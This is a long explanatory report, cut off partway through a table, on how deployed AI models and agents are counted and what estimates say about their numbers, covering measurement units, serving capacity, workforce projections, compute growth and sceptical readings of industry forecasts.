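# How many AI models and agents are deployed, and what the growth in their number means

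## What is counted when AI models and agents are counted

Deployed artificial intelligence (AI) consists of trained models, copies of those models (on phones, computers and servers) and agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks). No agency keeps a census of any of these. Totals from companies, software repositories and outside researchers range from a few thousand to almost a billion, mainly because these sources count different things.

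A model is a trained AI system defined by its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network, which training adjusts over many examples. Training produces a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Running a model to produce output is called inference. Some developers publish the file, making the model open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. Others keep the file on servers they control and sell access. People who download a model often compress it or train it further on their own data, so one base model can have thousands of derivatives. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date.

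Language models process text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. At each step of inference, the model uses all the text so far to produce one more token. An ordinary chatbot stops when its reply is complete. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as a web search or an edit to a file, and other software executes it and adds the result to the text. The model then runs again, and the loop continues until the task ends or the session reaches a limit.

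Researchers disagree about where a chatbot ends and an agent begins. Bengio and colleagues require a system that can adapt to complex tasks, use tools and act on its environment with little or no human oversight; *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the ability to make plans. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) set working tests rather than choose among existing definitions, including whether the agent reliably makes at least three tool calls on its own and whether it can write to a computer as well as read from it. They kept 30 of 95 candidate products, partly because they also required wide public interest or a large developer. A public list they consulted has more than 600. Companies use the word more loosely in marketing. According to The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, Microsoft spent months calling prompt templates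 "agents". All of these counts are of products, and a single product may have a million runs in progress or none.

### One file, many copies, many sessions

A copy is one set of a model's weights stored on a device or loaded on a server. According to Bengio and colleagues, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but once the weights exist, their owner can copy them onto any machine that can hold them.

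One copy of a model can handle many conversations at once, though, because a server loads the weights once and uses them to process many requests together, a technique known as batching. Batching is efficient because producing one token for one request uses only a small part of what a graphics processing unit (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models) can do in parallel. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026), a mathematical study of such servers, describes the usual form of batching. In each round, every active request advances by one token, finished requests leave and waiting ones join. The requests share the weights, but each needs its own cache, which stores intermediate results for every token processed and grows with each new one.

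Memory therefore limits how many requests a chip can handle at once. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 13 billion weights on an Nvidia chip with 40 gigabytes of memory. The weights took up a fixed share of about 65% of the memory, which left close to 30%, or about 12 gigabytes, for caches. Each token needed 800 kilobytes of cache, so a request of 2,048 tokens, the longest the model could handle, needed up to 1.6 gigabytes. The chip therefore had room for seven full-length requests at once, or nearly fifty of 300 tokens each.

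Software also affects how many sessions a server copy can handle at once. In the older serving programs that Kwon and colleagues measured, only 20% to 38% of the cache memory held real data, because the programs reserved space for the longest possible reply. Their own program allocates memory in small blocks and handled two to four times as much work without slowing the replies. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) tested four smaller models with limits from 1 to 512 simultaneous requests and found that they could also run out of cache space as the batches grew. These numbers are dated, because chips have gained memory since then and the largest models run across several chips. But the number of sessions still can't be calculated from the number of server copies without also knowing how long the sessions are.

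An on-device model has its weights on a phone or computer and runs on that machine's chip, usually for one person, and it can work without a network. Such models have to be small because, at two bytes per weight, even the 13-billion-weight model above takes 26 gigabytes, more than phones can spare. A chatbot app may contain no model and instead send the user's words to a server, which holds the weights and returns the reply. The company behind the app handles every request and can count them. The maker of an on-device model knows how many phones received the file, but learns how often people run it only if the phones send back usage data. Some assistants answer easy requests on the phone and pass hard ones to a server, so a phone with one of these assistants belongs in both counts.

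### Seven units

The question "how many AIs are there?" has no single answer because it does not name a unit. At least seven are in circulation.

| Unit | Who can measure it | Method | What it misses | What it counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct trained models | Outside researchers | Search of papers, releases and news | Unpublished models; thinly covered fields | Sizes and versions of one model, unless the rules exclude them |
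| Repository entries | The repository, or anyone who queries it | Automated listing | Models whose owners never upload them | A base model and its re-uploaded derivatives |
| Installed copies | Makers of devices, operating systems and browsers | Installation records; outsiders use downloads | Copies passed on by other routes | Updates and repeat downloads |
| Active users | The company that runs the service; survey researchers | Accounts active in a period; panels | People who share an account or work offline | People with several accounts or services |
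| Registered agents | Employers; sellers of identity software; public registries | Entries in a register | Agents that nobody registered | One agent in two registers |
| Concurrent agents | Cloud and model providers | Sessions open at one moment | Sessions on other providers' or private machines | Helpers that one agent starts, if each has its own session |
| Tokens processed | Model providers | Metering of input and output | Inference on users' own devices | Text that an agent sends through the model again at each step |

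The top two rows differ by a factor of more than 800. Epoch AI, a research institute, had 3,545 models in its database on 13 June 2026. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* requires that a model have reliable documentation and have been trained. Where a family has several sizes, the database prefers the one that took the most computing power. Less prominent models can wait months for an entry. Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight models, held 2.96 million by August, up from 2.43 million in January, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research. Epoch's count also includes closed models that Hugging Face never hosted.

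Much of the gap comes from derivatives. Derivatives of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, account for 151,448 entries, or about one in twenty, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. The OECD, which uses the repository's data for its charts, warns in its *Hugging Face Methodological note* that it cannot exclude double counting, since a user may download a model, adapt it and upload it under a new identifier. The number of repository entries is a fair measure of how much people publish, but it is far higher than the number of separate AI systems.

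Outsiders can't count installed copies directly, so they use downloads. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open models, uses cumulative Hugging Face downloads as its main indicator of adoption. *Economies of Open Intelligence* compiled weekly download histories through August 2025 for 851,000 models, which had 2.2 billion downloads in total. Downloads can undercount copies, because a company may download a file once and put it on a thousand machines, or overcount them, because an automated test may fetch the same file every night.

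Counting users avoids that problem but can count the same person more than once. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people who use general-purpose AI at almost a billion. Companies' user totals can't simply be added together to get a world total, because someone who uses three chatbots appears in all three. Records of what individuals do would help, but Epoch AI's database, drawn from the ChatGPT histories of 5,000 American survey panellists, covers only one product in one country. Epoch also estimates how much computing power the leading developers rent or use, measured in H100-equivalents (one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). These estimates can be used to work out how many agents could run, but not how many are running.

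Tokens seem the most exact unit because providers meter them for billing, but a rising total may mean either more agents or the same number running longer loops. Most tokens are text that models take in. In the agent experiments of *Workerville* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took in 259.5 million tokens and produced 6.8 million, a ratio of 38 to 1. Across the six models tested, the ratio ranged from about 20 to 47. The model takes in an agent's history again at every turn of the loop, so the same text can be counted many times. Providers can store and reuse earlier input, but they did not report this consistently enough for *Workerville* to count it separately. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the surge in token use to the spread of agents, which need far more tokens than single calls to a model.

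People most often confuse registered agents with concurrent agents. A registered agent is an entry in a list. In the register of Okta, which sells identity software, "Active" means someone has registered and activated the agent, whether or not it is doing anything. Deleting an agent from the register does not delete it from the provider's own application. Concurrent agents are sessions running at the same moment. Software can distinguish between the two. For example, Flowable's *Agent Instances* separates an agent's definition from each execution of it, though the list includes executions that have finished.

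The trade blog Rack2Cloud points out that an agent may use no computing power between runs and still keep its permissions and the triggers that will start it again. A security officer checking what could access the company's data therefore needs the register, while an engineer buying chips needs the number of agents running at once. Registers are also incomplete. IBM's *What is AI Agent Sprawl?* reports that 18% of organisations have a current and complete inventory of their agents. IBM is a vendor in this market and has a reason to stress the problem, but some agents are likely to go unregistered where any department can build its own.

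### An invented company, counted seven ways

Suppose a company trains one model and publishes it in three versions. It installs the model on 100 million phones, and people use it on 10 million of them on a given day. The company runs 2 million agent sessions a day on its servers. Each session lasts six minutes, takes in 200,000 tokens and produces 5,000. Customers have set up 500,000 named agents.

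There is 1 distinct trained model, and there are 3 repository entries, at least until other people start uploading derivatives. There are 100 million installed copies. If the company sends every phone one update, it will have recorded 200 million downloads, but the number of copies will be the same. Daily users include 10 million people on the phones, plus the people behind the agent sessions who do not also use the phone model, whom the company can count only by matching accounts. There are 500,000 registered agents. The servers process 410 billion tokens a day (2 million sessions × 205,000 tokens). If engineers halve the text that each session takes in, that figure drops to 210 billion, while the agents do the same work as before.

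Concurrent agents take one more step. The average number of sessions open at once equals the rate at which they start multiplied by how long each lasts, a result that queueing theory calls Little's law. Two million sessions of six minutes make 12 million agent-minutes. A day has 1,440 minutes, and

12,000,000 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 8,300.

On average, then, about 8,300 agents are running at once, one for every 60 in the register. If each server copy handles 50 sessions at a time, about 170 copies are enough to run them. But if all the sessions fell within eight working hours, 25,000 would be open during those hours and none at night. Similarly, only a small share of the phones that have the model are running it at any moment. If each daily user runs it for three minutes a day, that share is about 21,000 phones out of 100 million.

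The invented company could truthfully announce that it has 100 million AIs or half a million, and a critic could truthfully say that it has one. According to *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026), OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem in 2026, which is more than the invented company's average load of 8,300 for all its customers.

People who draw on these counts hold four views of what the growth means. Some see agents as a workforce whose size depends on how many the world's chips can run. Sceptics respond that the counts overstate what is in use, since a published, installed or registered system may not be used. Others think capability is spreading beyond anyone's control, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. A fourth group thinks the number of copies matters less than the few companies that train the models and run the servers. The four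 groups disagree about who controls a model once it is on somebody's phone or computer, whether anyone can find the agents that are running, and whether many agents acting at once bring risks that one agent does not.

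## The view that AI agents are a workforce limited by chips

Several forecasters and AI developers think of deployed AI as a labour force. In their view, once a model can do a job, the number of workers available for that job no longer depends on births, schooling or hiring. It depends on a division:

number of workers = available computing power ÷ computing power that one worker needs.

No country can double its adult population in a year, but chipmakers have more than doubled the computing power they sell each year, and any new chip can run copies of an existing model. Epoch AI describes this as the core argument that AI could cause explosive economic growth. If a shortage of labour limits growth, and if AI can fully replace human workers, the workforce can expand as fast as the supply of chips, and the economy can expand with it. Both are large assumptions. Most of the estimates below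 cover only how many workers the chips could run.

### From one training run to a population

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an early version of the argument in 2022. He reasoned that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. Training consists largely of running the model over trillions of tokens, so chips that can train it in a few months can also run a great many copies. Karnofsky was concerned about safety, because he thought AIs no smarter than people could still be dangerous if there were enough of them.

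The essay *Counting AGIs* (2024) states the argument as the division above and collects earlier attempts at it. It uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can, on its own. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the most explicit of the earlier attempts. He estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, over 115 days. The chips were therefore doing about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP every second. Producing one token takes roughly two FLOP for each weight in the model, or 10¹² FLOP for a model with 500 billion weights, which was his estimate for GPT-4. The same chips could therefore produce 3 million tokens a second. Davidson counted ten tokens a second as one worker, which gave him 300,000 workers.

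He then extended the calculation to later models. If the next model has ten times as many weights and trains on ten times as much data, training it takes a hundred times as much computing power, but producing each token takes only ten times as much. The chips built to train it can therefore run ten times as many copies, or 3 million, and one more step of the same size gives 30 million. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected faster growth. He pointed out that GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than the weaker GPT-3 had cost at release, and he assumed that the cost of running the best model would stay roughly flat. On that assumption, a hundred times as much computing power runs a hundred times as many workers, and he arrived at perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave less detail but expected a "country of geniuses in a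 datacenter", made up of millions of copies that each work at 10 to 100 times human speed.

All three assume that the developer runs its workers on the chips that trained the model. *Counting AGIs* defends this as a reasonable middle course. A developer that stopped training might have twice as much computing power for its workers, because Epoch AI's research suggests that it is best to split chips about evenly between training and inference. Renting more chips from other companies would be hard if every competitor wanted the same ones. The resulting estimates cover only one project's workforce, so if two or three projects reach the same point, the total is two or three times as large.

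The essay is mainly about a scenario in which AI reaches about human level and then stops improving for some years. The cause might be a technical plateau, a government pause, developers' own safety commitments, long preparations for the next training run, or a war over Taiwan that cuts off the supply of chips. During that time, AI's effect on society would depend largely on how many copies the existing chips could run. The United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, so 100 million AIs as productive as typical American workers would expand its full-time workforce by about three-quarters.

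### Why copying could bring increasing returns

New chips can also be used to train a better model. Epoch AI argues that AI has an economic property that human labour lacks, which it calls "train once, deploy many". Each person has to be educated separately, but one trained model can run on any number of machines, so a developer can spend far more on training it than anyone could spend on educating one person. Training a frontier model may take tens of thousands of GPUs, while running each copy takes a few dozen.

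Epoch expresses the argument as a production function f(T, I), where T is the computing power used to train a model, I is the computing power used to run it, and f is the output, such as lines of code of a given quality. Epoch assumes that running twice as many copies of the same model doubles output, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I for some function g. It also assumes that a model trained with x times less computing power produces the same output if it gets x^c times more computing power when it runs, where c is a constant. Developers make this kind of trade in practice when they train a small model for unusually long so that it takes less computing power to run, or when they have a weaker model produce many answers and pick the best. Together the assumptions imply that output is proportional to I × T^c.

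With twice as many chips, a developer can double both I and T, which raises output by a factor of 2 × 2^c. Epoch's earlier research put c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty, which makes the factor 4. In its worked example, a developer spends 10²⁶ FLOP on training and 10²⁶ on inference. Doubling the inference alone doubles output, and so does doubling the training alone, because the better model produces more per operation. Doubling both quadruples output for twice the total compute. If c were 0.5, the factor would be about 2.8, and if training could not replace inference at all (c = 0), it would be 2, with no increasing returns.

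Human economies have a milder version of this effect, because a larger population has more researchers, whose discoveries make everyone else more productive. AI systems could benefit from both research and copying. In a simplified economy where AIs manufacture chips and all the chips go back into AI, Epoch finds that growth keeps accelerating, since each doubling of the chips multiplies the growth rate by 2^c.

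Epoch also describes limits to the argument. Developers can usually trade training for inference over only a few orders of magnitude. For any given task, more training probably stops making a meaningful difference at some point, so the increasing returns end after some number of doublings. The basic version of the argument also ignores the fall in price that a large rise in output would cause. One of the "unrealistic assumptions" Epoch lists for its toy economy is that output rises in proportion to the number of AI workers. The view of AI as a workforce relies on something close to that assumption, because otherwise the number of workers would be a poor guide to how much work gets done.

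### OpenAI's chips converted into workers

The estimates so far mostly concern future systems. In October 2025 Epoch AI asked how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run with its existing hardware and model, GPT-5, on tasks the model could already do.

Epoch estimated from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or about 480,000, for inference. Chips running inference reach only part of their rated speed. Epoch assumed 5% to 30%, which gives about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. OpenAI does not disclose how large GPT-5 is, so Epoch guessed that the model uses 50 billion to 300 billion weights to produce each token. By these estimates, each token takes 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP, and OpenAI's chips can produce between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

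Epoch also made an estimate from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, and at 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for customers who build GPT-5 into their own software brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch combined this with its estimate from chips and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. It found some reassurance in Google's reported total, which works out to about 35 trillion a day. But the comparison is loose, because Google reported tokens processed, which very likely includes the text its models took in, while Epoch was estimating tokens generated.

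The harder step is deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work. Epoch did this in two ways. The first uses an estimate that people think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 180,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, over eight hours. The second uses software tasks from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day would take 800,000 to 8 million. For comparison, Epoch also looked at the older method of dividing computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.

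| Basis of the conversion | What one worker needs per day | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 tokens | About 80 million |
| METR tasks, few tokens | 800,000 tokens | About 24 million |
| METR tasks, many tokens | 8 million tokens | About 2.4 million |
| Computing power of a brain | About 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | About 100,000 |

Epoch combined the thinking-speed and METR conversions and arrived at a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom. The median is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million employees.

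The brain-based figure is so much lower because it assumes that an AI worker needs as much computing power as a brain is thought to use, 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about eight tokens a second. On Epoch's figures, GPT-5 needs between 1 and 5 trillion FLOP a second to match that rate, which is hundreds of times less than the brain estimate. The brain method also assumes that the worker runs all day, while the other conversions assume an eight-hour shift, which lowers the brain-based figure by another factor of three. Epoch says the brain-based result is about 500 times smaller than its own, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70.

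For an existing model, its actual consumption is a better guide than the brain's. Of the two token conversions, the METR one is sounder because it counts the tokens that GPT-5 used on tasks whose human working time is known. The thinking-speed conversion treats a GPT-5 token as equal to a token of human thought, which Epoch doubts. For example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens to translate a text than a person's thinking time would suggest. METR's tasks all involve software, though. If they are the better guide, OpenAI could run a few million to a few tens of millions of workers, but only on programming and similar tasks.

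Even seven million workers could matter if they all did one kind of work. Epoch put the world's working population at about a hundred times that number, but the leading AI developers together employ only about 10,000 people. If agents could do AI research, a few million of them would be hundreds of times as many as the people now doing it. Epoch also estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's debugging for $1 to $10, when the engineer would cost $50 to $100.

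### From memory chips to hundreds of millions of agents

A year later, Epoch made a larger estimate, covering the world's new AI hardware. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) start with the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips can be built. This fast memory sits beside a chip's processor and holds the model's weights and caches. Li and Bye used projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips could be built, measured in Nvidia GB300 equivalents. They then multiplied that number by the number of agents one GB300 can run at once.

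An agent here means one model session that runs without a break, of the kind behind coding tools such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Li and Bye found that the hardware could support tens to hundreds of millions of such agents running the most capable models. These agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Li and Bye cite an estimate that the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

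The number of employees is higher than the number of agents because an agent doesn't go home. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so each agent counts as

168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 employees.

Dividing by 4.2 converts the estimate of 140 million to 700 million employees into about 33 million to 167 million agents. Either range would be correct in a headline.

Li and Bye estimate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That is 11 to 57 times as many agents as it could run on the most capable models, and they would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Most of the difference comes from how many agents fit on each GPU, so the whole estimate is very sensitive to that number.

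### How many agents fit on one GPU

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, built a benchmark called AgentPerf to measure it. According to *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the company recorded coding agents as they fixed problems in public software projects. A session could run to 200 turns, and requests averaged about 27,000 input tokens and reached about 131,000. In the test, simulated agents replay these recordings on a set of chips, pausing after each tool call for as long as such a call usually takes, with a median of about one second.

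The number of agents that a chip can run depends on how slow a service users will accept, so AgentPerf sets speed targets first. At the most relaxed level for DeepSeek V4 Pro, three-quarters of requests had to produce at least 20 tokens a second, and 95% had to start their reply within ten seconds. The strictest level required 180 tokens a second and a start within three seconds. The software doubles the number of agents until the chips miss a target. If 64 agents pass and 128 fail, it tries 96, and it keeps narrowing the range until it finds the maximum.

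In Nvidia's published results for its own chips, the GB300 ran 57.5 concurrent agents per GPU and the older H200 ran 1.4, both using DeepSeek V4 Pro. At 57.5 agents per GPU, Li and Bye's estimate of 1.9 billion agents would require about 33 million GPUs. If the most capable models ran on the same number of GPUs, the range of 33 million to 167 million agents would mean one to five agents per GPU. Each additional agent per GPU would then add 33 million agents, with the working hours of about 140 million employees. This is only a rough check, since Li and Bye may have used another benchmark result.

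Nvidia's figures call for caution because Nvidia sells the chips and its engineers tuned the GB300 set-up, although Artificial Analysis ran and verified it. Artificial Analysis put together the H200 set-up itself and warned that it might have more room for improvement, so the figures probably overstate the gap between the chips. Artificial Analysis also lists speed requirements of 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second, while Nvidia lists 30, 100 and 300. On Nvidia's figures, the newer chip runs 41 times as many agents as the older one. Epoch, using a heavier workload and its own model of the hardware, puts the advantage at 8 times.

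Since publishing its first results, Artificial Analysis has stopped reporting a single maximum number of agents and now reports how much text a system processes in total at each speed, according to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. This is more accurate, because there never was a single maximum, but anyone who wants to count agents now has to choose a speed. Outsiders also can't run the test on closed models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, because they don't have the weights. For the most capable models, they therefore have to infer the number of agents per GPU from open-weight models or from prices.

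The number of sessions a chip can serve depends as much on their length as on the chip. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* modelled an open-weight system, Kimi K2.6, running on racks of 72 linked Nvidia GPUs. With requests of 8,000 tokens, a rack's total output rose as sessions were added, up to about 870 sessions, or 12 per GPU. With requests of 25,000 tokens, which are closer to what agents send, output stopped rising at 130 sessions, or fewer than two per GPU. A rack can take on more sessions than that, but each one slows down.

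The same researchers then estimated how many tokens a second all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 3.4 million GPUs, could have produced at the end of 2025. The estimate was 500 million if every request was 128,000 tokens long and 20 billion if every request was 8,000. They assumed that each user needs at least 35 tokens a second, which gives about 14 million simultaneous sessions with the longer requests and 570 million with the shorter ones. The chips and the model are the same in both cases, so the 40-fold difference comes entirely from the length of the requests.

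### How fast capacity is growing

Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI chips from company accounts and analysts' reports, using data up to late 2025. It estimates that computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. The data cover chips sold, some of which were not yet running because data centres take time to build. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the total exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026 and needed more than 10 gigawatts of power.

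More recent growth has been slower. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that newly sold computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The earlier rate is higher mainly because it includes 2023, when sales surged after ChatGPT's release.

These rates describe computing power. The number of chips grows more slowly because each generation is more powerful than the last. For example, shipments of one line of Google's chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues project in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that a stock of about 20 million AI chips will double every nine months, to about 200 million by the end of 2028. The 200 million figure is more plausible as a measure of computing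 power, in units of today's chips, than as a count of actual chips.

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The figures come from Epoch's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at the same time. Each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in its cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. Chips are usually measured by operations per second, but an agent with a long history also depends on memory, because the chip has to read the whole cache again for every token it produces. The index therefore accounts for the size and speed of a chip's memory, how quickly the chip exchanges data with other chips, and whether it can calculate with less precise numbers, which take up less space.

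The Russian press report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) compares all chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026, and gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 times for the growth. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, accounts for about 73% of the world's capacity for running agents but only half of its peak computing power. Blackwell chips have large, fast memory and fast links between chips.

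The index measures potential, leaving out how well the software works and how efficient a particular model is. When Epoch checked it on the model Kimi K3, a GB300 handled about half as much as the index predicted. A constant shortfall of that size would halve the number of agents without changing the growth rate.

Epoch also expects the growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, compared with 4.6-fold growth in the whole stock. Much of the jump came from one change of GPU generation, from the H200 to the GB300, which raised capacity per GPU 8-fold. Epoch estimates the gain from moving to Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, at about 2.2-fold. Power may eventually limit growth more than chips do. In the projections that *Counting AGIs* uses for the size of training runs, it becomes the limit in 2030.

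### Hours, use and revenue

Estimates in working hours don't measure how much the agents would achieve. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* distinguishes tests of whether an agent completes a task from tests of whether the hardware can serve its requests, and AgentPerf is the second kind. Its simulated agents replay recorded sessions, so an agent that spends six hours failing to fix a bug uses as much capacity as one that succeeds. Li and Bye acknowledge that their comparison covers only hours, and add that agents can work much faster than people, though the quality varies. The comparison would therefore understate the output of agents that work faster and overstate the output of those that fail. The METR conversion from 2025 handles this better because it counts the tokens needed for a task of known length, but it applies only to tasks that the model can do. It doesn't show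 how many such tasks there are. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a report on a November 2026 test in which none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Reaching 140 million employees would also require every chip in the estimate to run agents at all hours. Developers need many of their chips for training, and OpenAI used less than half of its computing power for inference, according to Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. Other chips answer chatbot questions or sit idle until data centres open. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* concludes that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers. In their revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of computing power serves paying customers. If the same share ran agents, there would be about 7 million to 33 million of them, working as many hours as 28 million to 140 million employees. That is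 still a large workforce, but it depends on customers having work for agents at night and at weekends. An agent that ran only 40 hours a week would count as one employee instead of 4.2.

Li and Bye calculate that selling that 20% at current prices would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue has been growing about fivefold a year, and if that continues it will reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Customers would therefore have to spend 2.6 to 5.3 times as much as the present trend implies. Li and Bye take this as a sign that companies may be building for even faster growth, or that many of the agents will have no work.

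Falling prices weaken the check, however. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. If customers in 2027 wanted agents only as good as those of 2026, and the price had fallen by a factor of 9, the same work would cost $290 billion to $590 billion. That is well within the trend, so revenue of $1 trillion would be consistent with all those agents being busy. If customers instead pay for the newest and most capable models, prices may fall much less, and revenue of $1 trillion, far short of $2.6 trillion, would suggest that agents were idle.

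Evidence from 2026 suggested a shortage of chips more than a surplus. *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold, and noted that Anthropic had cut customers' quotas at busy hours. The researchers called their measures of demand imperfect, partly because token totals mix small models with large ones. A surplus could still follow, because Li and Bye's estimate includes memory that manufacturers will ship only in 2027, and the data centres to house the resulting chips may open even later.

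## The view that the counts overstate what is in use

Sceptics accept that the world's chips could run millions of agents at once, but they doubt that so many are running or that the agents in published totals do much work. The firms that publish the largest totals often sell advice about agents. The sceptics' case depends on whether the large totals measure use or something easier to count.

### A billion agents by 2029

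One of the most quoted forecasts came from the market-research firm IDC in December 2025. *Agent Adoption* (2025) projects that more than 1 billion AI agents will be in active use worldwide by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025, and that they will carry out 217 billion actions a day. IDC counts agents inside other software, standalone agents from technology companies, agents that a business sets up with little or no code, and agents that developers build for a single company. One of its charts shows "active agents per day", so an agent seems to count if it does anything at all that day.

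A billion such agents would each perform about 217 actions a day. If an action takes 20 seconds, each agent is busy for about 72 minutes a day, so only about 50 million are running at any moment.

Gartner (2026), another research firm, forecasts that an average "global Fortune 500" company will have more than 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Across 500 companies, that is

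500 × 150,000 = 75 million agents,

compared with fewer than 7,500 in 2025. Gartner therefore expects a ten-thousandfold increase in three years, while IDC expects a 40-fold increase in four. The two firms also start from very different places. IDC's forecast implies that 25 million agents were active worldwide in 2025. If Gartner is right, 500 of the world's largest companies had fewer than one in 3,000 of them. Perhaps almost all the agents were somewhere else, but it is more likely that the firms count different things. Gartner's announcement doesn't define "in use".

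Companies could reach Gartner's number more easily if it includes agents added to software they already have. Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% a year earlier. If a supplier adds an agent to a program that 100,000 employees use, the company could count one new agent or 100,000 before anyone has used it.

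Gartner (2026) expects AI agents to outnumber salespeople ten to one by 2028, but expects fewer than 40% of salespeople to say that agents have made them more productive.

Both firms have a commercial interest in the subject. IDC sells research to technology suppliers, and in its article it urges them to prepare for exponential growth in the number of agents. Gartner advises the executives who buy technology. Its announcement lists six steps for controlling "agent sprawl" and refers clients to its reports on governing AI. These interests don't make the forecasts wrong, but readers can't check how either firm arrived at its number, because IDC's article names its forecasting model without giving the inputs and Gartner's announcement gives no method.

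### What IDC's unit means

IDC's other figures allow a partial check. It expects the agents of 2029 to use 3.7 trillion "tokens/calls" a day, at a cost of more than $68 billion a year. If the unit is tokens, each action uses

3.7 trillion ÷ 217 billion ≈ 17 tokens,

or about 13 words. A typical request from a coding agent contains about 25,000 tokens. The implied price is also odd. At $68 billion a year, a million tokens would cost about $50. Prices that Epoch AI quotes for 2026 put a million output tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about $30, and IDC expects the cost of an action to fall by 87%.

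The total is also too low to be a count of tokens. In July 2025 Google reported processing about 980 trillion tokens a month, or roughly 32 trillion a day, which is more than eight times what IDC expects from all the world's agents in 2029. By May 2026, according to Epoch, Google was reporting 1.2 billion tokens a second, or about 104 trillion a day. Google's figure covers search summaries and chatbots as well as agents. But Epoch also cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or 2 trillion a day, which is about half of IDC's number.

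If the unit is calls, meaning requests to a model or to other software, each action takes 17 of them, which is believable for an agent that looks things up as it works. But each call would then cost about five thousandths of a cent, which makes sense only if most calls go to ordinary software and not to a large model. *Preparing for the Agent Economy*, an IDC presentation (Perilli, 2026), leaves the unit unclear. One slide labels the 3.7 trillion "Tokens/day", and others define a "TeraToken" as a trillion "tokens/calls".

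A call to a model can involve thousands of tokens, so a figure that combines the two can't be used to estimate how many chips the agents would need. But this problem doesn't show that IDC's figure of a billion agents is too high. If the 3.7 trillion are tokens, IDC has badly underestimated how much text agents process. The check suggests that IDC didn't base its forecast on the volumes that AI companies were already reporting.

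### How the question changes the survey

Surveys ask companies what they are doing now. They give more modest results than the forecasts, but they also disagree with one another.

| Survey | Who the figure covers | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 501 executives | Large-scale, coordinated use of several agents | About 15% |
| Gartner | Organisations | Agents deployed | 17% |
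| IDC | Enterprises in the United States | Agents in production | 40% |
| McKinsey | Respondents from large organisations | Agents being scaled up | 40% |

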